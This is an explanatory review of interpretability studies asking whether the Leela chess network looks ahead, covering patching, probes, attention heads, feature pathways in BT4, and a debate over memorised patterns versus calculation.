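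To test this, they set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet removing one of them can change the move it chooses.

The timing also fits the patching results. The target of the third ply matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the target of the first ply matters most after layer 12. L12H12 probably helps cause this shift, but removing the weight has an effect smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information, or Leela's move may not depend on it in those positions.

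### Heads that follow the pieces

The third ply is valuable because of what it does, such as attacking the king. If Leela evaluates a rook on h4, it should connect h4 to the squares a rook could reach from there. Many of Leela's attention heads have this pattern. By inspecting random examples, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads and found them spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found at most a handful for queens, whose moves combine those of rooks and bishops, and left out kings and pawns because they were difficult to study.

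For each puzzle, they blocked the flow of information out of the third ply's target square in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, they would zero every weight in the 29 rook heads that has h4 as the key, except those with d4 as the query, because the network needs the link between d4 and h4 to consider the rook's move. The aim was to hide the move's consequences while leaving the move available.

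The example only illustrates the test, because it ends in mate on the third ply. The researchers used puzzles with a longer principal variation, to leave further consequences to analyse. In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5.

In a puzzle like the example, this intervention would zero not one weight but 63 in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, so a large effect might mean only that the network was badly damaged. Two controls are evidence against this explanation, because blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect, and so did blocking information from a random square. The damage depends on combining the right square with the right type of piece, even though that piece is not on the square yet.

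That combination is the best evidence here that Leela represents a particular piece making a particular move. The patching result on its own could mean that h4 matters for some reason unrelated to a rook. Jenner and colleagues caution that the piece-movement heads probably serve simpler purposes too. A rook head that links h4 to h8 could be computing whether the line between them is open on the present board. That would be useful for considering Rh4, but a network could use it without representing a sequence of moves.

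### Predicting the third ply with a probe

The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter, but they don't directly show that the network encodes which move comes next. For that, the researchers trained a probe. Its form follows from what they had found in L12H12. An attention head computes the weight between two squares by comparing their vectors, and in this head the comparison often favours the target of the third ply. The probe makes the same kind of comparison, with weights of its own:

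Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third plies, y is any of the 64 squares, and h_y is the vector for y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. The probe takes the dot product of the two 32-number vectors to get a score for y.

In the example, the probe starts from g6, the target square of the first ply, taken from Leela's own output. It compares the vector for g6 with the vector for every square, and its prediction is correct if h4 scores highest. The probe is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors separately, so it can detect a match between them, which a linear probe cannot.

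A second probe of the same form predicts the source square of the third ply from its target:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t₃ + c′)

Given h4, this probe should choose d4. The researchers trained it with the true target, and at test time gave it the first probe's prediction.

They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% (±1) after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% (±2) on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. The choice of settings, including the number of dimensions to which U and V reduce the vectors, made almost no difference.

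Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the probe on the random copy learned something. It could use the target of the first ply and any information about the pieces that passed through the random weights. Jenner and colleagues didn't measure an input baseline, but the random copy is a reasonable substitute. The gap of 77 percentage points must come from what Leela learned in training.

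The choice of puzzles makes this result more impressive. Little Demon 2, a small network, gives the third ply a probability of at most 10% even when the first two plies are already on the board, yet the probe finds that move's target square in Leela's activations two plies earlier. But the choice of puzzles also makes the high score possible, because every puzzle has a predictable reply and a single best continuation. Positions with several good lines might not have a single third ply for a probe to find, so 92% is not an estimate of how often Leela represents its next move in ordinary play.

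In episode 38.3 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Filan asked Jenner how solid the probing result was. Jenner answered that it would be very suggestive on its own but hard to interpret. Jenner considered the interventions more robust, but said that connecting them to look-ahead takes some interpretation.

The team tried to edit the future move that the probe decodes by subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations. This often made Leela play worse, but other changes to the activations had effects of similar size. The team also has no result in which adding a direction makes Leela choose a move that fits a different future. In this respect the evidence is weaker than it is for the boards inside transcript models, where Nanda and colleagues could change a disc in the decoded position and the model would produce moves that are legal on the new board.

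### Sacrifices

Filtering with a weak network made the puzzles harder and also raised the share in which the first two plies have the same target square, from 47% in the original data to 83%. This usually happens because the first move is a sacrifice, as in the example, where the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there. Small networks are probably bad at finding sacrifices, so the filter kept a disproportionate number of puzzles that have them.

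Jenner and colleagues therefore split the puzzles into those where the two targets coincide and those where they differ (about 3,800 puzzles). All the effects are weaker when the targets differ, but the pattern is otherwise similar for most of the experiments, so sacrifices can't explain the whole result.

L12H12 is the exception. When the targets differ, removing the attention weight between the targets of the third and first plies has less effect than removing the head's 4,095 other weights, the reverse of the result on the full set. Patching the head's output also has much less effect in these positions. The researchers suggest that the head may have a different function there. Their findings about it therefore apply mainly to sacrifices, and how information about the third ply reaches the first in other tactics remains an open question.

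The overlap also makes the main result ambiguous. Information that travels from h4 to g6 could be about either the knight's move to g6 or Black's capture there. To separate these, the researchers used the puzzles where the targets differ and removed the weight in L12H12 that carries information from the target of the third ply to that of the second. This had even less effect than removing the weight to the target of the first. The difference is only weak evidence for the first ply, because the head has little effect in these puzzles in either case.

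### The missing reply

In the puzzles where the first two plies have different target squares, the second ply's target is one of the "other squares" in the patching experiment, whose effects are small. One might expect it to matter about as much as the third ply's target, since a chess player who calculates this combination thinks of the knight move, Black's capture and the rook move in order. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why it doesn't.

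They offer two explanations. The replies in these puzzles are obvious, since even Little Demon 2 finds them, so Leela may need little computation to represent them. Or it may be that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first ply look any worse. The second explanation follows from how look-ahead evaluates a move. For a line three plies deep, the value of the first ply is

V(a₁) = min over a₂ of max over a₃ of v(a₁, a₂, a₃)

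where a₂ is the opponent's reply, a₃ is the player's next move, and v is the value of the resulting position for the player. Taking away the player's best a₃ can only lower V. Taking away one of the opponent's replies can only raise it or leave it the same. In the example, if Black couldn't capture on g6, the knight's check would already be mate. An experiment that measures falls in the probability of the first ply should then find the third ply important and the second one unimportant, even in a network that represents both.

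Patching doesn't remove a move so neatly, so this argument is only approximate, but it means that the small effect of the second ply is not strong evidence against look-ahead. The small effect does leave a gap in the evidence for look-ahead. The experiments show that Leela uses information about its own next move, but give little sign that it uses the opponent's reply, which connects Leela's two moves. A network could have learned to associate the knight's arrival on g6 with the rook's move to h4 while representing very little of what happens in between.

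The researchers also don't know why target squares matter more than source squares. Information about the rook's move seems to be mostly on h4, although their hypothesis would equally allow it to be on d4.

### What the choice of puzzles allows

All of these results come from tactical puzzles that Leela solves, so the selection may have produced them. Any network that reliably solves these puzzles, by whatever method, must have information about whether the combination works. In the example, that includes whether a piece on h6 would block the rook. We should therefore expect some activation to contain this information. But solving the puzzle doesn't require the information to be on the square where the rook will land, or to travel from there to g6 through a single attention weight. A reader of Jenner's post objected that a network with a memorised pattern for this sacrifice would also need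 to represent whether h4 is available, and patching alone can't rule out this explanation.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the effects depend on Leela getting the answer right. They collected 8,648 puzzles that meet the same conditions, except that Leela's final output is wrong even though an intermediate layer has the solution. They repeated all three analyses and found similar patterns. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, which is to be expected because Leela already gives the correct move a lower probability in these puzzles. The signs of look-ahead are therefore not limited to puzzles that Leela solves. But these puzzles are also a selected group, since an intermediate layer has the solution in all of them.

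Replying to a comment on the post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem "much less prevalent in random states" than in tactical puzzles, though this was an informal impression. Jenner also noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. Jenner told Filan that even among the selected puzzles, some show no effect, though the effects are usually large where they appear. The team looked at some of the puzzles with no effect by hand and could often find a reason, but Jenner conceded that such explanations needn't convince anyone else.

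Choosing the positions where a network is most likely to look ahead is a legitimate way to show that it sometimes does. The first version of the paper called the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in neural networks, and the conference version calls them "clear evidence". The selection would be a serious flaw in an estimate of how much of Leela's play depends on look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues don't offer one. They list their focus on unusually complex positions as a limitation and say they would need to understand how look-ahead combines with simpler heuristics before they could judge its overall role. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that simpler heuristics often determine the move without it.

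### The unknown algorithm

The researchers also acknowledge that they can't describe precisely how Leela looks ahead. In the interview, Jenner described two procedures that would fit the experiments. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as mate on h4, and search for a way to prepare it. Or it might start from possible first moves, compute a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate the first moves. Both procedures would store information about the rook's move at the h4 square and send it to g6, so the patching and ablations can't distinguish them.

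Only the second procedure would count as search. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and don't claim to have found search. Later studies of Leela go further. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports evidence of look-ahead along longer and alternative lines, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report what they call parallel reasoning in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

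## How far ahead Leela looks and whether it compares moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz looked for evidence that Leela represents the fifth and seventh plies and a second line of play. Lin and colleagues traced the computation behind each candidate move in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network.

### Grouping puzzles by their squares

The effects Jenner and colleagues measured were stronger when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to. Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by which of the three plies share a target square, labeling each ply with a digit and giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice in the running example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three plies have different targets. In a 122 puzzle,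 the player's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

Longer lines are labelled the same way. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent twice captures the piece the player has just moved, and the player's third move goes to a new square.

Cruz used the fine-tuned copy of Leela that reads only the current board. The three- and five-ply lines came from the 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected, and the seven-ply lines from a new set of about 2,200. Cruz analysed only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

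### The fifth and seventh plies

For most groups of five-ply puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth ply lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended on how the line reached that square:

| Last three targets | What happens | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| AAC, as in 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
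| ABC, as in 11234 | All three plies land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC, as in 11233 | The player captures the piece that just replied | Barely visible |

The third ply follows the same order, with the strongest effect in 112 puzzles and the weakest in 122 puzzles. Cruz concludes that Leela probably processes the two plies with similar mechanisms. This would make sense if the network had learned a general way to handle "they capture, then I move there" and applied it at more than one depth.

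The evidence for the seventh ply is much weaker. The order in the table holds only partly, and patching has small effects. In the 1123456 group, where every player move has a different target, a probe found the target of the seventh ply only slightly more often in Leela than in a randomly initialised network. Cruz describes this ply as close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The choice of puzzles may have weakened this result. Cruz used puzzles in which Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the first three plies, but set no such condition for the fifth and seventh. In some puzzles, Leela might not choose the listed seventh ply even with the position just before it on the board, so there would be no reason to expect that move in its activations six plies earlier.

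The abstract's claim that Leela processes "board states up to seven moves ahead" therefore needs two qualifications. The count covers both players' moves and starts with the one Leela is about to make, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. The experiments also tested for the square where a piece lands, not the state of the board at that point.

Patching showed almost no effect from the opponent's moves, and no reply with its own target square had a significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any group. But in 12345 puzzles, the probes found the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, usually peaking at layer 13. The opponent's second reply was harder to find than the player's move after it. Leela does seem to encode the replies, which partly fills the gap that Jenner and colleagues left, but this doesn't show that Leela uses them.

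### A division of labour among attention heads

L12H12, the head that carries information from the third ply's target to the first's, also moves information from the fifth ply's target to the third's and the first's in 11223 puzzles. In a few groups of seven-ply puzzles, it has a small role in carrying information from the seventh ply's target directly to the first's.

The head's importance varies a lot between groups of puzzles. Patching its output had the largest average effect in the 112 group, where it lowered the log odds by 0.73, enough to take a 50% probability to about 33%. In the 122 and 123 groups, no single head had a strong effect, so either several heads do this together or Leela solves these puzzles in another way.

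L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries information from the third ply to the first in some five-ply puzzles, and matters more when there is no mate. It has little effect on three-ply puzzles. L13H3 has a similar but weaker role. Patching L11H10 and L11H13 affected some groups, but ablating their connections between the relevant squares had very little effect, so their function is unclear.

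These findings are evidence against Leela using a single look-ahead procedure for every position. It seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of tactic, and some of these mechanisms work at more than one depth. The patterns also have exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth ply, but it carries information from the third.

### Two lines in one position

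To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz needed positions with two good first moves and an obvious continuation after each. Leela had to give each first move at least 30% probability, then give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up in each line. The two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

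Patching the target square of move B consistently raised the log odds of move A, and vice versa. Patching the target of the follow-up to B often did the same. Cruz's four groups contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line.

The first of these results is close to inevitable. The policy head turns a score s for each move into a probability, and the log odds of A are

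log odds(A) = s_A − log Σ e^(s_m), summed over every legal move m except A

If A and B are the only serious candidates, the log odds of A are roughly s_A − s_B, the difference between their scores. Lowering s_B by 0.5 raises the log odds of A by about 0.5, even if s_A doesn't change.

The result for the follow-up is more informative because it suggests that B's score depends on a move two plies later, just as A's score depends on its own follow-up. Leela would then be looking ahead along two lines in one pass. But the two lines might be compared only in the formula above, after the last layer. Testing whether they interact earlier would require measuring the raw scores and checking whether damage to B's follow-up changes s_A.

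The attention patterns suggest that the lines mostly don't interact. In these puzzles, L12H12 carried information from each follow-up to the first move of the same line, with no significant flow between lines. Cruz did see some flow between lines in a few handmade positions with two different mates in two, but no puzzle in the Lichess collection had two such mates. Leela sometimes chose neither mate in the handmade positions, so they may be too unlike its training data to show how it usually behaves.

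Jenner described a more suggestive test in the interview with Filan. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, the team intervened on one of the moves, and the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to taking a maximum or to a logical "or".

No formula after the last layer compares moves for the value head, so something inside the network must combine the two attacks. It could do this without comparing moves. If the network added up the evidence for a win and the total levelled off near certainty, losing one attack would lower the value estimate only a little, but losing both would lower it a lot. The team ran this experiment on only a few positions and never published it.

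### Breaking BT4 into readable features

Lin and colleagues tried to find every part of the network that contributes to a given move, rather than choosing squares in advance. The network, BT4, has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and it represents each square as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. A mate in five takes nine plies, but a network can find the first move without representing the last.

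A single number in BT4's activations usually has no clear meaning, because the network spreads each piece of information over many numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore trained substitutes that do nearly the same computation as the network's components, but with parts that people can interpret.

The substitute for a feed-forward (MLP) network is called a transcoder. For a square with input vector x, it computes

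z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first step gives each of 16,384 features an activation and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second step adds up the output vectors of those 30 features to approximate the original component's output. The sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues used are similar, but they reconstruct their own input instead of approximating a component's output.

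The substitute for attention is called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Each Lorsa feature carries just one number between squares. Its activation at square i is

z_i = Σ A_ij (w · x_j), summed over all squares j

where A_ij is the attention that square i pays to square j, and w picks out one quantity from the vector of square j. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed to another, so a researcher can see, for example, that a feature on h7 got its value from the bishop on d3.

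To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule to describe them, and checked the rule with a program. One feature seems to mean "the opponent's rook covers this square along the row". The rule held for 99.3% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 23.8% of the squares where the rule held. It is probably one of several features that are each active on some of these squares.

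A pathway links the features that influence a particular move. The researchers removed each active feature in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. For their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest influence. They linked two of these if removing the earlier one changed the activation of the later one by more than 10%.

The substitutes' typical error is up to 30% of the size of the original output, and they explain as little as about 60% of its variation, with the worst results for attention in the middle layers. A pathway can therefore miss part of the computation. The interventions are more reliable than these errors suggest, because Lin and colleagues made them in the original network and used the substitutes only to decide what to change.

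### A mate in one that gets 28.8%

In their main example, White can give mate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by the bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move, Qxh7+, a probability of only 28.8%. Its top move is the pawn capture fxg7+, at 35.8%, and the queen capture Qxd7 gets 26.1%. This failure is unusual, since BT4 finds almost all mates in one.

Three Lorsa features, in different layers, carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. Blocking the connection between d3 and h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger intervention, which pushed the activations in the opposite direction, lowered it to 0.7%. The smaller change is the fairer measure of what these features contribute, because the stronger intervention did more than remove them.

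The next experiment concerned Black's rook on f7, which can't capture the queen on h7 because a black knight on g7 is in the way. The feature for squares covered by the opponent's rook was therefore active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. A later feature that marks h7 as a target for the queen disappeared, and one that marks squares where the queen could give mate weakened by 31.5%.

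This edit is more specific than any that Jenner and colleagues made. It caused the network to represent one particular falsehood, that the rook defends h7, and the network's move preference changed as the rules of chess would require. The result is also direct evidence that BT4 accounts for a possible reply, since a defended square matters only because the opponent could capture on it.

The third experiment is harder to explain. White's pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but ablating the feature that detects the pawn raised the probability of Qxh7+ to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect, raising the probability to 91.7%.

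Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes BT4 overestimate White's defences. Because the pawn protects the queen on h3, they say, the network treats moving the queen as less urgent. To support this explanation, they suppressed a feature for queen exchanges that had weakened when they ablated the pawn. Suppressing it raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. It also made Qxd7 more likely, whereas ablating the pawn had cut that move from 26.1% to 0.3%. The proposed causal chain therefore can't account for most of the effect of ablating the pawn.

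The raw scores suggest another explanation. Ablating the pawn raised the mate's score by 1.49, but lowered the scores of fxg7+ by 3.05 and Qxd7 by 4.19. On its own, the rise in the mate's score would have increased its probability only to about 64%, while the fall in the two rivals' scores would have increased it to about 72%. Without the pawn, White's king may be so exposed that anything other than immediate mate looks dangerous. In that case, the mate's probability rose more because the network rated the alternatives lower than because it recognized the mate.

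### Separate pathways

In this position, the pathways for the three moves used mostly different features. To see whether this is typical, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways for the two most probable moves in many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move, then divided the number of features that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one.

| Positions | Overlap | Roughly how many of 100 features are shared |
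|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Network confident | 1.63% | 3 |
| Network undecided | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues also measured how features affect one another. In high-confidence positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

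The network's design explains some of this separation. The policy head reads only a move's two squares, so information about the move has to end up on them, and in BT4 nearly all of the influence is on those squares by the last layer. Two moves with no square in common can hardly share features at that stage. Moves by the same piece share a starting square, and their pathways overlap most.

The figures for confident positions need particular caution. In these positions, the best move's probability is at least 80 percentage points higher than the second's, so the second can have at most 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly study moves with probabilities above 25%, because the effects on less likely moves are noisier. Some of the apparent separation could therefore come from noise in choosing the features for the unlikely second move.

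Measuring influence by probability can also make the pathways look more separate than they are. When two moves share most of the probability, a feature that makes one more likely tends to make the other less likely. If the ranking favours features that support a move, the pathways will look separate even where the same feature entered both evaluations. It would be better to compare effects on the raw scores.

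### Scoring moves and comparing lines

Even if the pathways are as separate as they appear, this would neither show that BT4 searches nor count against it. A program can analyse each first move separately, score it and play the move with the highest score, and whether that is a search depends on how the program arrives at each score.

A network that searches would score the knight sacrifice by how well White can do against Black's best defence. If Black would be mated after capturing the knight but could refute the attack with a king move, the score would be low. A network that only adds up favourable signs, such as a check and a rook that can reach h4, might still score the sacrifice highly. Both networks would score their first moves in parallel, and their pathways could look equally separate.

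None of these experiments tests that difference directly. Like Jenner and colleagues, Cruz required the reply and the follow-up in each line to be nearly forced, so the only real choice was between first moves. Cruz also found ten puzzles in which the same first move had two different mating follow-ups. Both follow-ups seemed to support that move, but L12H12 contributed little. The choice in these puzzles was also the player's, whereas a search has to find the opponent's best defence.

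A better test would use positions where the opponent has two plausible replies and only one refutes the player's move. If the network compares the replies, hiding the refutation should raise the score of the player's move, while hiding the harmless reply should change it little. The rook experiment in BT4 is a partial test. A false defence of h7 lowered the score of the mate, but there was only one possible recapture, so the network had no second reply to compare it with.

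This report defines search as comparing several lines of play, and by that definition Cruz's results suggest a very shallow search. Two lines of three plies each seem to influence Leela's choice, and the policy head compares their scores. There is no good evidence yet that either network compares lines at any later point, as a chess engine's search does at every turn.

### Later positions or only later moves

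Looking ahead could also require something like a transition model, a representation of how each move changes the board. In the running example, the rook on h4 gives mate only because the pawn has left h7 to capture the knight, so Leela has to account somehow for the fact that the pawn has moved.

The network might represent the position after the capture, with h7 empty and a black pawn on g6. Or it might represent only a few relations between pieces on the current board, such as that the h7 pawn can capture on g6, that this pawn blocks the h-file, and that the rook can reach h4. Together, these facts would favour the sacrifice.

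Most of what researchers have found fits the second description. Cruz, like Jenner and colleagues, looked for future moves on the squares involved in them, and found that the squares pieces start from have a negligible direct effect. The rules in the features that Lin and colleagues describe mostly concern the current pieces and their available moves. One feature marks squares from which an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, even with up to two pieces in the way. Such a feature lets a network detect a threat along a blocked line without working out how the board will look once the line opens.

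Lin and colleagues also traced BT4's pathway for the same knight sacrifice. The pathway contains features for the h7 pawn guarding g6, a cluster of features for a rook attack from h4, and a late attention feature that carries information from h4 to g6. This evidence is more complete than that from the older network because it includes the opponent's reply. But the pawn also guards g6 on the current board, so the pawn features don't have to describe a later position.

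The best hint that BT4 represents the consequences of a move comes from a middlegame position in which it gives 42.7% to Ne5, a sacrifice that strong players can miss. Lin and colleagues interpret parts of the pathway for this move as the opening of the d-file for White's rook, a later queen check on f7, and the reply Qe7. The file would open only after the knight moves. However, this interpretation rests on feature activations in one position, and Lin and colleagues don't report interventions that test it.

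A probe for the later position would need a strict baseline, because simply copying the present board would give 95% accuracy. The knight's move and the pawn's capture change only three of the 64 squares (the one the knight left, g6 and h7). Only those squares are informative, and even there a probe might succeed by combining the present board with the predicted moves. A researcher would then have to edit only Leela's representation of the later position, for example by restoring the pawn to h7, and check whether Leela becomes less likely to play the sacrifice while its representation of the present board stays the same.

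## Look-ahead or memorised multi-move patterns

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead. The main objection is that Leela may instead have memorised patterns such as the knight sacrifice on g6. A reader raised this objection in the comments on a post about the paper and published a test of it later in 2024.

### Patterns that span several moves

On the critic's account, the network first learns that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then recommends the sacrifice too often, and further training adds exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough examples, the network judges the sacrifice correctly without calculating the moves that follow.

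Patching h4 would also harm a network that had memorised multi-move patterns, so the critic concluded that the experiments can't separate the two explanations, even in principle. Both sides accept that Leela has the relevant information, but they disagree about how the network got it.

Let T(b, a) be the position after move a on board b, and v the evaluation of a position. A network that looks ahead three plies computes something like

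score(a₁) = v(T(T(T(b, a₁), a₂), a₃))

with the same T and v for every kind of position. A network that recognises patterns computes the score directly from the present board:

score(a₁) = Σ w_k · [pattern k is present in b]

Here w_k is the weight of pattern k, and each pattern has its own exceptions. The two formulas can agree on every position that resembles the training data but disagree on a new combination. Suppose no training game contained a bishop that could block this mate. The first formula would still reject the sacrifice, because v would reflect Black's legal reply to the rook's check. The second would have no exception for the bishop and would recommend the sacrifice.

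In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner replied that these extremes lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the pattern only for the exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn that the h7 pawn is effectively pinned and so doesn't really protect g6, which would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. Each step makes the pattern more general, and no single step turns it into look-ahead. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that its attention heads do similar work across a broad range of positions. However, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position, which limits this generality.

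Part of the disagreement is about what "look-ahead" means. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but settled for a much broader definition. Under it, a network looks ahead if it represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. The team chose this definition mainly because it was what they could show. The critic reserved "look-ahead" for a calculation that gives near certainty, even about mating combinations nobody has seen before. A sufficiently general multi-move pattern could count as look-ahead for Jenner but not for the critic.

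### A test with composed problems

Leela's value head offered a way to test the objection. If Leela finds the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, the value head should also give a high probability of winning. If Leela only recognises the move as promising, that probability may stay moderate.

The critic used composed problems, which people invent rather than take from games. They resemble Leela's training data less than ordinary puzzles do, and their composers usually try to make the solution hard to guess. The critic collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 left, all with White to move and win.

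Many of these problems were still unsuitable because, in a typical "mate in four", White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 mate problems, and overall it solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. It gave White an average winning chance of about 40% when it found the first move, whatever the depth of the mate, and about 30% when it missed. Even among the problems it solved, the average winning chance it gave White fell to around zero when White was far enough behind in material, whereas a person who had found the mate would ignore the missing pieces.

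The result for depth is weak evidence against look-ahead. The critic suggested that composers give short problems more surprising first moves because those problems leave fewer later moves to show something clever in. Short problems would then be harder for reasons unrelated to calculation. A mate in n also takes 2n − 1 plies, so a mate in four takes seven, which is about the limit of the look-ahead anyone has found in Leela. Look-ahead of that kind could make mates in two or three easier, but would make little difference between a mate in five and a mate in eight.

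The trend is the opposite on other puzzles, where the newer Leela network BT4 solves fewer mates in five than mates in three. This doesn't prove look-ahead either, because longer patterns are rarer and should be harder to memorise.

The winning chances are better evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose that Leela gives a 95% chance of winning when it has worked out the mate and 30% when it has only guessed the move. An average of 40% would then mean that it had worked out about 15% of the mates it solved:

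0.95f + 0.30(1 − f) = 0.40, so f ≈ 0.15

The true share could be quite different, because the problems Leela solves may look better for White at a glance than those it misses. But an average of 40% would be hard to explain if Leela usually calculated these mates to the end.

The critic's conclusions were not entirely consistent. They accepted that the findings also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps, but they also wrote that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at forecasting results. A test on one unusual kind of problem is not enough to support that second claim.

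### Jenner's reply

Jenner thought the problems were so hard that Leela often didn't understand them and found the first move partly by luck. A move can look natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. This was why the researchers had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Leela is more likely to have recognised the tactic when it finds a move that the weaker network misses.

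Based on this explanation, Jenner predicted that the weaker network would give the correct first moves in the composed problems a fair amount of probability. Jenner also expected Leela to be less confident than on the paper's puzzles and to often get later moves wrong after finding the first. The paper's interventions were expected to have smaller effects too. Jenner offered to test these predictions on the critic's problems.

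The critic had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected people to object that this would select problems such networks are bad at. Both filters favour a particular answer, since composed problems are likely to show Leela guessing and the paper's puzzles are likely to show it using whatever look-ahead it has. We can't tell from either set how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on look-ahead.

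Jenner and the critic agreed on much in the end. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic acknowledged that Jenner had been careful to claim only look-ahead, while their own criticism was aimed at claims of "search" and "reasoning".

The critic and Jenner still differed over what an algorithm would look like. The critic expected a network that learns one to reach a turning point in training, after which it could discard much of its stored knowledge because a general procedure had replaced it. Researchers have seen this happen in small networks that learn simple tasks, but the critic doubted that it happens in Leela. Jenner described a spectrum from a pure look-up table to exhaustive tree search without any chess knowledge, and placed Leela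 far from both ends, with no obvious turning point between them. The paper's claim was only about a particular structure in the network's computation.

### The helpmate experiment

The critic also proposed fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. If Leela had a general look-ahead procedure, it should adapt quickly, even though most of the patterns it had learned from competitive play would be useless.

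For a line of three plies, the change from ordinary chess is small:

ordinary chess: max over a₁ of min over a₂ of max over a₃ of v

helpmate: max over a₁ of max over a₂ of max over a₃ of v

A network that ran through these steps would need to change only how it chooses the opponent's reply. But Leela would have an advantage even without such a procedure, since it already represents how pieces move and which squares they attack. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network, mostly because of knowledge that is closer to pattern recognition than to search. The critic conceded that the result would probably be hard to interpret.

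A better comparison would be with a network that has similar chess knowledge but little reason to look ahead, such as one trained to predict which squares each piece attacks and which moves are legal. If Leela learned helpmates much faster than that network, knowledge of how the pieces move and attack could not fully explain its advantage.

### Reading a policy at each layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela plays the solutions it seems to find internally. They adapted the logit lens, a method from language-model research, which passes a network's intermediate activations to its output head to show what the network would predict at that stage.

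Leela's design makes this difficult, because every layer rescales the vectors after adding its own contribution:

h_new = Normalise(α · h + f(h))

Here f is the layer's attention or feed-forward component and α is a constant. To read the policy after layer k, the researchers set f to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. The policy head then turned the result into probabilities for the legal moves.

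They played the resulting policies against one another and estimated Elo ratings. The policy read from the input scored 351. The rating rose to 993 after the sixth layer but only to 1117 after the twelfth. It then jumped to 1356, 1670 and 2268 over the last three layers.

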